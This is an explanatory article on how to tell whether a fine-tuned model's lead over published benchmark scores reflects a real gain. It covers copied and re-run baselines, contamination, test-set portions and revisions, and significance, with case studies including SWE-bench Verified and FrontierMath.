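# When a fine-tuned model beats published benchmark scores: how to tell whether the gain is real

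## What it means to beat a published score

Researchers usually show what a new AI model can do by scoring it on a benchmark, a standard test, and comparing its score with those of earlier systems. Many papers do this with a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained further on data the researchers chose. They report that it surpasses systems whose scores other people published months or years earlier. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how similarly the two systems were tested and on how they differed besides the fine-tuning.

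### Benchmarks, models and baselines

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset holds questions with known answers, and the metric turns a system's answers into one number, usually the percentage it got right. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives an example question from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. It asks how far someone runs in a week if they do three 60-metre sprints on three occasions, and the answer is 540 metres. Some benchmarks combine several others. A score on GLUE, a test of language understanding, is the average over nine smaller benchmarks.

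Benchmark builders usually divide their data into training, development and test parts, a division called the split. Competitors may use the training part however they like, but the test part, or test set, is only for scoring, because a system could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. A paper may compute its score on all or part of the test set, and the questions it used are called the test portion.

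A language model is first trained on a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data chosen for a task, a language or a style. The model a fine-tune starts from is its base model, which may itself have been fine-tuned.

A baseline is an earlier or simpler system that authors compare with a new one. They can train or test it again themselves, which gives a re-run baseline, or copy its published score from an earlier paper, report or leaderboard. Copying is common. *The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of 40 technical reports on downloadable language models, found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight re-ran the competing models under one evaluation setup, meaning the same prompt, examples, tools, sampling settings, answer extraction and scoring rule.

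### From a results table to "state of the art"

The usual results table has a row for each system and a column for each benchmark, with the best number in each column in bold. Lin (2018) described how language researchers reuse such a table from paper to paper, each team adding a row for its own improved model, so that the table becomes an unofficial leaderboard. Lin thought this healthier than the habit in search research of picking convenient competitors. The system with the best score is then called "state of the art", which, as Raji and colleagues define it, means only that it has the most favourable score on the benchmark's metric.

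Readers tend to infer more than that. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) took ten public leaderboards that average over several tasks or datasets and compared the top models on each in pairs. Oh checked whether the lead was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, whether the leader won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether the lead survived the removal of up to a fifth of them. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one check. The failure rate ranged from 39% on a leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to 75% on one for time-series forecasting. Some of these failures may occur because the models are good at different things, which is not a flaw in the measurement, and Oh accepts that an average is a sensible guide for choosing a model. Oh objects to calling a model "state of the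 art" because it ranks first on a benchmark, since the phrase suggests a broad superiority that the average does not establish.

### Three claims that rest on one table

A table with a new system in the top row can serve as evidence for three claims, which need separate names because authors and readers slide easily from one to another:

- The score claim: this system scores higher on this test.
- The method claim: this training method or dataset is better than the earlier one.
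- The task claim: this model is better at the task for which the test stands.

Suppose a laboratory fine-tuned a model on worked arithmetic problems in 2023 and published a score of 70% on an arithmetic benchmark. In 2026 a second laboratory fine-tunes a much newer base model on its own worked problems and scores 80%. The score claim is true. But the newer base model already scored 82% before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it on the 2023 problems would have raised its score to 85%. The second laboratory's dataset is therefore worse, and the method claim is false. The newer base model's training text also contained many of the benchmark's questions with their answers. On freshly written problems of the same kind, the 2026 system gets 60% right and the 2023 system 66%, so the task claim is false too. A reader cannot learn any of this from the two published scores alone.

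### The inference and its premises

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow an approach from the theory of psychological testing. A score supports a conclusion only in combination with assumptions, and whoever draws the conclusion should write those assumptions down and look for evidence on each. They compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can undermine the whole inference, however sound the others are.

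For a fine-tuned model that surpasses a published score, the argument has seven premises.

1. Both scores come from the same questions; otherwise one system may have had the easier test portion.
2. Both systems received the questions in the same language and wording; otherwise translation or rephrasing may have changed how hard the questions are.
3. Both teams had access to the same training data; otherwise the gap may reflect what the earlier team could not obtain.
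4. Neither system's training data contained the test questions or close copies of them (contamination); otherwise a score may partly reflect recall of the answers.
5. The baseline's authors trained it well and from a comparable starting point; otherwise the new system has beaten a poor specimen of the old method.
6. Both teams measured in the same way; otherwise the gap may come from a prompt or a scoring rule.
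7. The difference is larger than chance would produce; otherwise a repeat of the test could reverse the order.

The conclusion is that the change credited with the higher score, either the new training method or the new data, made the system better. If that change is a dataset, the third premise applies to all the other training data.

Each of the three claims depends on a different set of these premises. The score claim requires only that the questions, wording and measurement match and that the gap exceeds chance. The method claim requires all seven premises. The task claim does not require equal training data or a well-trained baseline, since a model that improved because it had more data has still improved. It does require clean training data, and it also requires that the test represent the task, which is not one of the seven premises.

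How strictly to read "in the same way" is debatable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for identical scoring criteria in every comparison. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability.

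Benchmarks grew out of competitions whose rules ensured most of the conditions for a fair comparison. In the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Competitors received the same public training data, and a referee scored their entries on data they had not seen. A team that compares its model with a score copied from a paper has no referee, so it has to check for itself that the comparison is fair.

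Rankings of models trained on the same data have held up rather well. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs that systems sort into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt its test set from new photographs, models did 11% to 14% worse but their order stayed the same. This supports trusting benchmark rankings, but it carries over only partly to language models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that these models train on huge collections of web text whose contents outsiders do not know, so a worse model may rank higher simply because it "crammed better for the test". There is also no settled procedure for authors to follow yet. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices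 for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### What a difference is made of

Even a single score mixes several things. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) writes it as the joint product of the questions, the prompt, the sampling settings, the scoring rule, the model and measurement noise. Subtracting a published score from a new one therefore subtracts one whole bundle from another. With a term for each premise, the observed difference is

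D = C + Q + L + T + K + B + M + e

where D is the new score minus the published score, in points (one point is one percentage point of a benchmark score), and C is the effect of the credited change. The other terms are the effects of different questions (Q), different language or wording (L), unequal training data (T), contamination (K), a badly trained baseline (B), different measurement (M) and chance (e). When one of the first six premises holds, its term is zero. The last premise cannot remove e, but if it holds, D is too large for e to explain. With all seven in place, D is a fair estimate of C.

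The unwanted terms can be negative. If a team tests its model on harder questions than those used for the baseline, the real gain is larger than the table shows, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a gain is false. But the table reports only D, not the separate terms. A matched comparison, in which the two systems differ only in the thing credited with the gain, avoids this problem by making the unwanted terms zero.

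*open-sci-ref-0.02*, by Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, shows how much the matching matters. They trained models from scratch on C4 and on FineWeb-Edu, two collections of web text, and compared their average scores over 11 benchmarks with those of models of the same size that the company Hugging Face had trained on the same data.

| Models | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Gain from FineWeb-Edu |
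|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 50.6% | 54.1% | 3.5 points |
| Newer reference models | 54.8% | 56.7% | 1.9 points |

Each row is a matched comparison of the two datasets, and FineWeb-Edu scores higher in both. But a team that trained only the newer C4 model and compared it with Hugging Face's score for FineWeb-Edu would have found C4 ahead by 0.7 points. Its score claim would be true, but it would be wrong to make the method claim that C4 is the better dataset, because the newer models' better training procedure outweighed the weaker data.

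These figures also show a weakness in the sum. The newer training procedure adds 4.2 points when measured on C4 but only 2.6 on FineWeb-Edu. Some of that discrepancy may be chance, but the size of one effect often depends on whether another is present, and then there is no single correct way to divide up the difference. *Augur* (2026), a paper on a system for rehearsing how people might react to product and policy changes, gives an extreme case. It fine-tuned several base models with the same recipe and dataset, and tested each on the same 50 cases before and after. The effect of the fine-tuning can only be stated for a particular base model, because Llama-3-8B's score rose by 44 points while that of Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, fell by 40.

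When a second feature changes along with the one credited for a result, the score measures both together, and no reanalysis of the published numbers can separate them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) makes this general point while examining a test of whether models give way to users who contradict them. Separating the two effects requires a new run in which only one of the features changes.

### An older worry

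The problem predates language models. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of research on search systems. Dozens of experiments had reported improvements, often statistically significant, but the paper found little evidence that search had improved. The baselines were generally weak, and many scored below the median system from the original evaluations. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), found that 108 publications used 83 different test collections, all derived from 11 original ones, so few results could be compared directly.

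Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, pointed out that the survey's own graphs compared results from short queries with record scores that mostly came from longer ones. When short-query results were compared only with each other, some papers had beaten the best earlier system, and on some collections most had. The survey's finding about weak baselines still held after this correction, and it was strengthened by the 2016 experiments, in which a significant gain over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one. A technique that improved a weak baseline sometimes harmed a strong one.

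### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a team fine-tunes a base model and tests it on 400 of a benchmark's 2,000 questions, translated out of English. The model answers 312 correctly, a score of 78.0%. An earlier paper reported that the baseline scored 75.0%, answering 1,500 of the full 2,000 questions correctly in the original English. The team copies the 75.0% into its table and reports that its model beats the baseline by 3 points.

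Several things could explain the 3-point lead. The fine-tuning may have produced all of it, or a larger gain that a harder test partly hid. The 400 questions may be easier than the other 1,600, and the translators may have made them easier still or spoiled some of them. The new base model's training text may have included the English originals. The earlier team may have trained its baseline carelessly, or marked as wrong some answers that the new team's scoring rule would accept. And 400 questions may be too few to tell a 3-point lead from luck.

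## Using published scores as the baseline

The team in the invented example copied the baseline's 75.0% from an earlier paper. It could instead have re-run the baseline on the same 400 translated questions, which can go wrong in different ways from copying. Re-running may mean training the earlier system from scratch or, if the trained model is publicly available, just testing it on the questions.

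### What each choice risks

A published score comes from people who knew their own system and wanted to report the best number they could get. Copying that score saves the time and cost of reproducing it, and prevents the new team from lowering the baseline by running the old system badly. The drawback is that the earlier team measured under its own conditions, and its paper may not describe them well enough for anyone to match them.

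In machine translation, small unreported choices can move a score by several points. Researchers mostly use BLEU, which scores the overlap between a system's translation and a human one from 0 to 100. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) prepared the output of one Chinese-to-English system in several common ways, such as lowercasing it or separating words from punctuation, and scored each version. The scores ranged from 36.6 to 39.5 for the same translations. A lead of 1.1 points, they remark, would count as significant evidence of a better system in most papers in the field.

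Re-running the baseline avoids this, because one team puts the same questions to both systems and scores the answers by the same rule. But that team benefits if the baseline scores low, and even without cheating, researchers naturally spend more effort adjusting their own system than a competitor's. In the sum for the observed difference D, the main risk from copying is in the terms for questions, wording and measurement (Q, L and M), while the main risk from re-running is in the term for a badly trained baseline (B).

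Research on SMOTE shows how comparisons can turn out when researchers test their own methods against others. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class in a dataset. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 studies that each proposed a method for datasets with a rare class, and 68 of them reported their own method as the best overall. Whenever a later study included an earlier winner, it ranked that winner below its own proposal. In 2019, Kovács, who had no stake in the ranking, tested 85 related techniques under one protocol. The average scores of the ten best were all between 0.901 and 0.904 out of 1.

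This pattern arises partly because researchers seldom publish a method that loses, and some later methods may really be better. But some of the comparisons were also uneven. One team chose its own method's settings from 294 configurations and SMOTE's from two.

A re-run can also mislead a team that isn't trying to favour any system. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes such a case in automated machine learning, where software picks and tunes a model within a time limit. The researchers added a feature to their own system, ORCETRA, and repeated a test on 131 datasets. ORCETRA's wins rose from 70 to 91, while those of a competitor, AutoGluon, fell from 44 to 28. The computer had been busier during the second test, which made the feature seem to work. Competitors that kept to the time limit got less computing done, and AutoGluon scored worse than before on 88 of the datasets. ORCETRA took longer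 instead, with a median of 146 seconds, up from 97.

The researchers conclude that results from different runs are comparable only if someone measured every system again together. By that rule, a team that re-runs its baselines in spring and adds a new model to the table in autumn is reusing old baseline scores, and would need to run the baselines again alongside the new model to compare them.

### How common copying is

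Marie and colleagues read 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and noted whether each compared its system with scores from earlier work. Few did before 2015. In 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% did, and it was often unclear whether the scores were comparable.

Copying seems to be at least as common in reports on open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For the November 2026 audit *The novelty exposed*, Bahaeddin Türkoğlu examined 40 such reports, drawn at random from 64 that met the audit's criteria. Of the 40, 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores, eight re-ran every competitor, and ten do not make clear where all their comparison scores came from. Eighteen of the 22 copied only some of their scores, so a single table in these reports can contain numbers from several evaluation setups.

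For this audit, two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, separately coded every report and supplied a quotation for each answer. A third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quotations exist, but it could not check whether the models had understood them, and no human has yet checked the coding. The first two models agreed about re-running for 85% of the reports and about copying for 82%. The counts of eight and 22 could therefore change by a few reports, but hardly by enough to make re-running the usual practice.

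Türkoğlu also looked for tests of the architectures and training methods that the reports claimed were new. Twelve reports made no such claims, and the other 28 made 73 in total.

| Evidence for the claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Matched comparison, with and without the new part | 19 |
| Comparison in which other things changed too | 20 |
| No comparison | 34 |

These figures are less certain than the counts of copying, because the first two models often listed different claims and seven of the 19 matched comparisons depend on Grok's reading. A claim without a matched comparison may still be true.

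Re-running every competitor can support the claim that a model scores higher without showing that its method caused the gain. The report on Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023, gives results for all its competitors from the developers' own evaluation pipeline, so every model was measured the same way. But the report includes no test of the model with and without its main design features, so readers cannot tell what those features contributed.

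### Copying in the open

Readers can allow for a copied score only if the paper discloses the copying. Intharah and colleagues found a paper with a table in which six columns exactly repeat another research group's results on all nine datasets the two papers share. The later paper says that it uses the same datasets but not that it copied the results.

A report from Amazon does this much better. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe a further-trained version of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and compare it with nine other models. They tested their own model and three of the others in one evaluation setup. For the remaining six they copied published scores, and they followed four rules:

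1. The developer's own report or model card comes first.
2. If it gives no score, they take one from another developer's report or from a leaderboard, and prefer a source that tested several models in one setup.
3. The leaderboard of the benchmark's owner overrides any other report of the same score.
4. They use a score only if its source names the same version of the benchmark as theirs, and they drop a score without a version even when it is the developer's own.

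They then list the source of every copied number. In each row, they bold the best score among the four models they tested themselves, and they call the six copied columns reference points only.

Such rules are useful because published scores for one model can disagree, and without a rule fixed in advance, a team could pick whichever number suits it. Three reports give Qwen3.5-122B scores of 92.92%, 90.36% and 89.48% on AIME 25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Nvidia reports 58.29% for GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard shows 45.34%. In February 2026, the owner changed 54 questions and the model that grades the answers, which may account for some of the gap.

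*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting AI evaluations, proposes flagging a model's benchmark score when different sources disagree by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. This rule would flag the 13-point disagreement over GPT-OSS-120B but not the 3.4-point spread for Qwen3.5-122B. Many papers claim an advance on a lead smaller than 3.4 points, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that a narrow win is real.

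The fourth rule had the side effect of lowering a competitor's score. The developer of Mistral-Small-4 reports 63.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but does not say which version it used. Chang and colleagues replaced that number with one from another company's report, 57.9%, which is 5.7 points lower. Their own model scored 76.4%, higher than either figure. In a closer comparison, the choice might have decided which model came out ahead, and a reader could have seen that from the list of sources.

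However, openness does not make the numbers comparable. Tau2-Bench tests customer-service agents, with a second language model playing the customer. Changing only the customer model moved some scores by as much as 23.7 points. On the retail part of the benchmark, the Amazon model scored 85.3%, while the copied score for Qwen3.5-122B is 62.6%. The Amazon team used Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer, but the source of the copied score does not identify its customer model. The 22.7-point gap is smaller than the largest change from switching the customer model alone, so it provides almost no evidence that the Amazon model is better.

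### Published scores as a check on re-runs

A team that re-runs its baselines should still compare the results with published scores. If a re-run score is well below what others have reported for the same system, the team should explain the shortfall before it claims an improvement. Stoltz and colleagues mention a re-examination of seven papers on training language models to reason, in which the supposed gains vanished because the papers' baseline scores were far below those reported earlier for the same models.

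Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, made this check across graph machine learning, a field that deals with network data such as molecules or citation links. Ritzert used language models to collect 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers, and compared each with the best value that another paper had already published for the same method and dataset. In 67.1% of the papers examined, at least one result was significantly lower than a value already published.

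The shortfalls were often large. Ritzert measured the gap between each low baseline and the best score of any method on its dataset. In 38.5% of the cases, replacing the paper's figure with the best published score for that baseline would have closed at least half of the gap. On Peptides-struct, a dataset of small protein fragments, a simple, long-established method achieved the best score once researchers tuned it properly. The paper that introduced the dataset had reported a much lower score for that method, which made newer, more elaborate models look like a bigger advance than they were.

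The 67.1% counts papers, however, and only 16.8% of individual results fell significantly below an earlier value. If each result had that chance independently of the others, a paper with six comparable results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one such result. A long table is therefore likely to include a low baseline even when most of its baselines are sound.

Luck also affects the comparison, because Ritzert measured each result against the best earlier value. Suppose 20 teams run the same method correctly and their scores scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of the 20 will typically be about 80.9%. A twenty-first team that runs the method just as well and gets 80% will seem to have a baseline nearly a point too low.

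The statistical tests guard only partly against this. Ritzert did not correct for the many comparisons, and counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. When a paper gave a standard deviation but not the number of runs, Ritzert assumed four, which makes a difference harder to establish if the true number was larger.

Some of the comparisons may be between different versions of a method. Ritzert's system matched methods by name, so it counted "GCN" and "GCN (tuned)" as the same method, and two papers can also use one name for versions with different components. Ritzert acknowledges that results from different evaluation protocols may also have been grouped together despite safeguards.

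Missing results have the opposite effect. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the results the system extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of those it should have found. Some of the missing results must be high, so a baseline that looks acceptable may be below the best published value.

The true share of papers with a poor baseline could therefore be lower or higher than 67.1%, and the figure does not show how many of their conclusions would change. It does show that authors who ran or quoted a weaker baseline often had a better published number available. Poor baselines were less common for a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, which fits the idea that authors use good baselines more often when these are easy to look up. A team that re-runs a baseline would be sensible to report both its own score and the best published one, and to explain any gap.

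### When nobody can re-run the earlier system

Sometimes a team has to use the published score because the earlier authors never released their system or a company has withdrawn the model. The team can then match everything else as closely as the records allow. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, did this for 24 papers.

They wanted to know how often Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, could replace the paper's own method. Jev takes a text and a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. This reverses the usual comparison, because the published systems were mostly fine-tuned classifiers, which sort texts into fixed categories, while Jev had not been trained for the task.

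1. They selected the papers before seeing any of Jev's answers, and fixed each test set and its question before putting any test item to Jev. They chose by hand from 18,201 conference papers and included 15 that they expected to be hard, so Jev's success rate describes only this sample.
2. They kept each paper's split, label definitions and metric. They wrote the questions from the paper's own prompt or its instructions to human annotators, and tuned nothing on the test answers.
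3. They traced each published score to a particular table and page, and reported every score they could not reproduce. For LegalSeg, a set of sentences from legal texts, the paper's headline score did not follow from the predictions its authors had released. Šuppa and Kopčan compared Jev with another system from the same paper, whose score they could reproduce exactly.
4. They logged every departure from each paper's procedure. The entry for six papers is "none". Other entries record that they removed 46 non-English abstracts, read some scores off a bar chart, or had to rebuild a test set. One paper dropped out because they could not build a comparable test, which left 46 test sets from 23 papers.

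The log records differences from the published tests that a results table alone would omit, so readers can discount individual results. Jev's second-largest win, by 11.7 points, was over FENICE, a system that checks summaries for factual errors. According to the log, the test items differ from the paper's, and the intermediate data behind FENICE's best score are not public, so Jev was compared with a different version of FENICE.

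### Twelve matches or eight wins

Šuppa and Kopčan counted the outcomes in two ways. Under their first rule, Jev "matches or beats" a method if it scores higher or at most 0.5 points lower. Jev did so on 12 of the 46 test sets.

Their second count allows for chance. They randomly resampled the items in each test set 10,000 times to see how much Jev's score might vary, then tested whether its difference from the published score was too large to be luck. Because they were making 46 such tests, they used a stricter threshold. They called a result "parity" only if the data showed that the true difference was under one point in either direction. Jev was significantly above the published method on 8 test sets and significantly below it on 30. The other 8 were inconclusive, and none showed parity.

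None of the 12 matches lies below its published score, so the published totals fix how the two counts overlap.

| First rule | Significantly above | Parity | Inconclusive | Significantly below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Lower by more than 0.5 points | 0 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 34 |

The counts differ because the first rule checks only whether Jev's score was at least as high as the published one, while the tests check whether the scores would probably come out in the same order with another sample of questions. On BIORC800, a set of 160 medical abstracts, Jev and the paper's method both scored 90.8. That counts as a match, but 160 abstracts are too few to show that the two are equally good to within a point. On SDPRA, a set of 2,789 scientific texts, Jev led by 91.3% to 90.7%. With a standard error of about half a point, the true difference could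 be anything from slightly negative to about 1.6 points.

The first count may be enough for someone who wants a cheap replacement for a fine-tuned classifier. A paper that claims to surpass an earlier system needs the second, and should not describe an inconclusive result as a tie. Even the second count is somewhat lenient, because for 31 of the 46 test sets it treats the published score as exact, although another training run of the same method might have scored differently. The tests also could not use the more sensitive paired method, which compares two systems question by question, because only a total score was available for the earlier system.

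The strength of the published method affected the result even more than the choice of rule. Jev matched or beat the published method on all 8 test sets where that method had not learned from the paper's own labelled examples, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had.

### Wins on rebuilt tests

In a further experiment, Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods 500 labelled training examples and a validation set for choosing settings. One method was fine-tuning the open language model Qwen3.8-27B, which they did on 13 tasks. For five, they had the original test set, in two cases without its non-English texts. For the other eight, they had to reconstruct the test set or the inputs to the model because the original releases were incomplete.

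The fine-tuned Qwen model beat the published method on one of the five original test sets, by 0.2 points, and on four of the eight rebuilt ones, by up to 6.0 points. The other methods that learned from the 500 examples beat a published score only on rebuilt test sets.

The published methods had generally trained on the papers' full training sets, so a win with 500 examples needs explaining. The results suggest that some of the rebuilt tests were easier than the originals. A newer and larger base model is a less likely explanation, because that advantage should have appeared on the original test sets too. The results also suggest that rebuilding can make a test harder, since the fine-tuned model's worst result, 10.8 points below the published score, was on a rebuilt test. The evidence is thin because the eight rebuilt tasks come from only three papers, and three of the tasks use the same essays.

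A team that has reconstructed a benchmark's test can check it by running a system whose score on the original is known. If the system's score differs by several points on the reconstructed test, the two tests probably differ, and beating a published score by a similar margin is little evidence of a real gain.

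## Different portions and versions of the same test

Two scores can carry the same benchmark's name and still come from different questions. A reconstructed test set, like some of those in Šuppa and Kopčan's study, is one way for this to happen. There are at least four others:

- A team tests its model on a subset of the questions, because the rest cost too much to run or fail on its computers.
- A team reports a score on the development set and compares it with a published score on the test set.
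- A team pools the data and draws a new random split, which changes both the training examples and the test questions.
- The benchmark's owner corrects or removes faulty questions after the earlier team published its score.

Any of these makes the argument's first premise false, so Q, the term for different questions in the sum for D, may no longer be zero.

Scores on a development set are biased upward even when the set is no easier than the test set. Authors use the development set to choose settings, such as how long to train, and keep the version of the model that scores best. That version's score is probably inflated by luck, like the highest of many published scores for one method. The inflation would disappear on the test set, where the competitors' published scores were measured.

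### How an easier portion creates a gain

In the invented example, the new team tested its model on 400 of the benchmark's 2,000 questions. Suppose that half of the 2,000 are easy and half are hard, and that the baseline gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. On the full test it scores

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75.0%,

which is the published score. Now suppose that 240 of the 400 questions, or 60%, are easy. On that portion the baseline would score

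0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78.0%,

which is exactly what the new model scored. The whole 3-point gain disappears, although both teams counted correctly. The error can also go the other way. If only 40% of the 400 questions were easy, the baseline would score 72.0% on them, and the new model's real lead would be 6 points.

Whether such a lopsided portion is plausible depends on how the team chose it. In a random draw of 400 questions, the share of easy ones would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and fewer than one draw in 100,000 would reach 60%. A 60% share would be unsurprising, though, if the team took the shortest questions because they cost less to translate, or dropped the ones its translators found difficult.

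If the earlier team released the baseline's answer to each question, the new team can rescore the baseline on the same 400 questions without running it again. This removes the difference in questions but not the difference in language.

### How far missing questions can move a score

Without those answers, a reader can still work out the most that the missing questions could matter. Suppose a model scores s, written as a fraction, on n of a benchmark's N questions. It got sn questions right. If it would have failed every missing question, its score on the full test would be sn/N. If it would have answered all of them correctly, its score would be (sn + N − n)/N. So

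sn/N ≤ full score ≤ (sn + N − n)/N.

The width of this range is (N − n)/N, the share of questions that are missing. In the invented example, the new model answered 312 of 400 questions correctly, so its score on all 2,000 could be anywhere from 15.6% to 95.6%. The range is useful only when few questions are missing.

SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks. In each task, a model must fix a reported problem in a real Python project. Developers have often left out tasks that would not run reliably, for example because their tests need network access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the number of tasks behind several sets of scores.

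| Scores | Tasks used | Tasks missing | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Epoch AI's own runs | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |

Suppose one model scored 75% on 477 tasks from a 500-task test, and another scored 73% on 489. On the full test, the first would score between 71.6% and 76.2%, and the second between 71.4% and 73.6%. The ranges overlap, so the first model might not lead on the full test. But both models were tested on at least 466 of the same tasks, and results for each task would allow a direct comparison on those.

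The effect is usually much smaller than the bound. For Epoch's 16 missing tasks, the worst case of 3.2 points would require a model that solves every other task and none of the 16. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard that uses all 500 tasks would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16. Models on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so most of the excluded tasks were solvable.

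This check covers only one model, and a portion that leaves out 23 tasks may differ more from the whole. But if a model leads by ten points and the scores leave out 3% of the tasks, a reader can disregard the omission. For later releases, Anthropic avoided the problem by fixing the troublesome tasks and using all 500.

### Two published scores for o3

A much larger discrepancy arose on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished math problems that Epoch AI maintains and OpenAI funded. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved around 10%.

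Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's result differs from Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model take actions and use tools. It may have allowed the model more computation per problem. Or OpenAI's result may refer to an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

Different problems could explain only part of the gap, provided that the set of 290 kept nearly all of the earlier 180. o3's score of just over 25% on 180 problems means it answered at least 45 correctly. If it had failed all the other problems in the set of 290, it would still have scored 15.5%. Epoch had also made ten problems public and left them out of the 290. If o3's 45 correct answers included all ten, 35 would remain, or 12.1% of the 290.

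Direct evidence supports other causes for the difference between o3's published scores. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, described the public version as a different model that ran with less computing power. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. A fine-tuned model that scored 15% in the spring of 2025 would have beaten o3 or lost to it badly, depending on which published score it was compared with.

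Two portions of FrontierMath can give very different results, even with the same model and test conditions. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest group, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20 to check for contamination. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems (18%) and ten of the 20 (50%), for an overall score of 31%. Contamination would have produced the opposite pattern, with better results on the problems that OpenAI could see.

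Chance could account for much of this difference, because both portions are small. GPT-5.4 Pro later showed a similar gap on Tier 4, scoring 25% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% on the withheld ones, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that the gap was not statistically significant. On the easier Tiers 1–3, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, by 52% to 42%, and that difference was not significant either. Whatever the cause of the Tier 4 gap, comparing GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the 20 withheld problems with another model's score on all 48 would have given GPT-5.2 Pro a 19-point advantage.

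A question that fails to run may also still count toward the total. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4, connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch's procedure generally counted such problems as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. If it had also solved the eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which also had many connection errors, Epoch instead took a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and retried until every one had run. Both decisions appear in the leaderboard's notes, but a team that copies only the scores will omit them.

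### When the owner corrects the test

Epoch AI's early quality checks, on a random sample of FrontierMath problems, suggested that about 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released on June 12, 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

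Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models generally scored higher on the new version of FrontierMath, while their rankings stayed similar. Some of the increases were very large. In April 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 35.4% on Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from an AI consultancy, reports 72.5% for the same model on the new version and attributes most of the rise to the corrections.

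The published counts allow a rough check on that explanation. A score of 35.4% is 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The new version removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected 12. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems, and each of the 12 corrections turned a failure into a success, it would have solved 29 of the remaining 41, or 70.7%. The changes could therefore explain nearly all of the rise, but only if all 19 helped GPT-5.5. Luck or different test settings probably contributed as well.

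Subtracting a score on the old version from a score on the new one therefore does not measure progress. Suppose a team had fine-tuned GPT-5.5 in July 2026, scored 60% on the corrected Tier 4, and compared that with the 35.4% in OpenAI's table. It would have reported a gain of almost 25 points, even though the fine-tuned model was worse than its base model.

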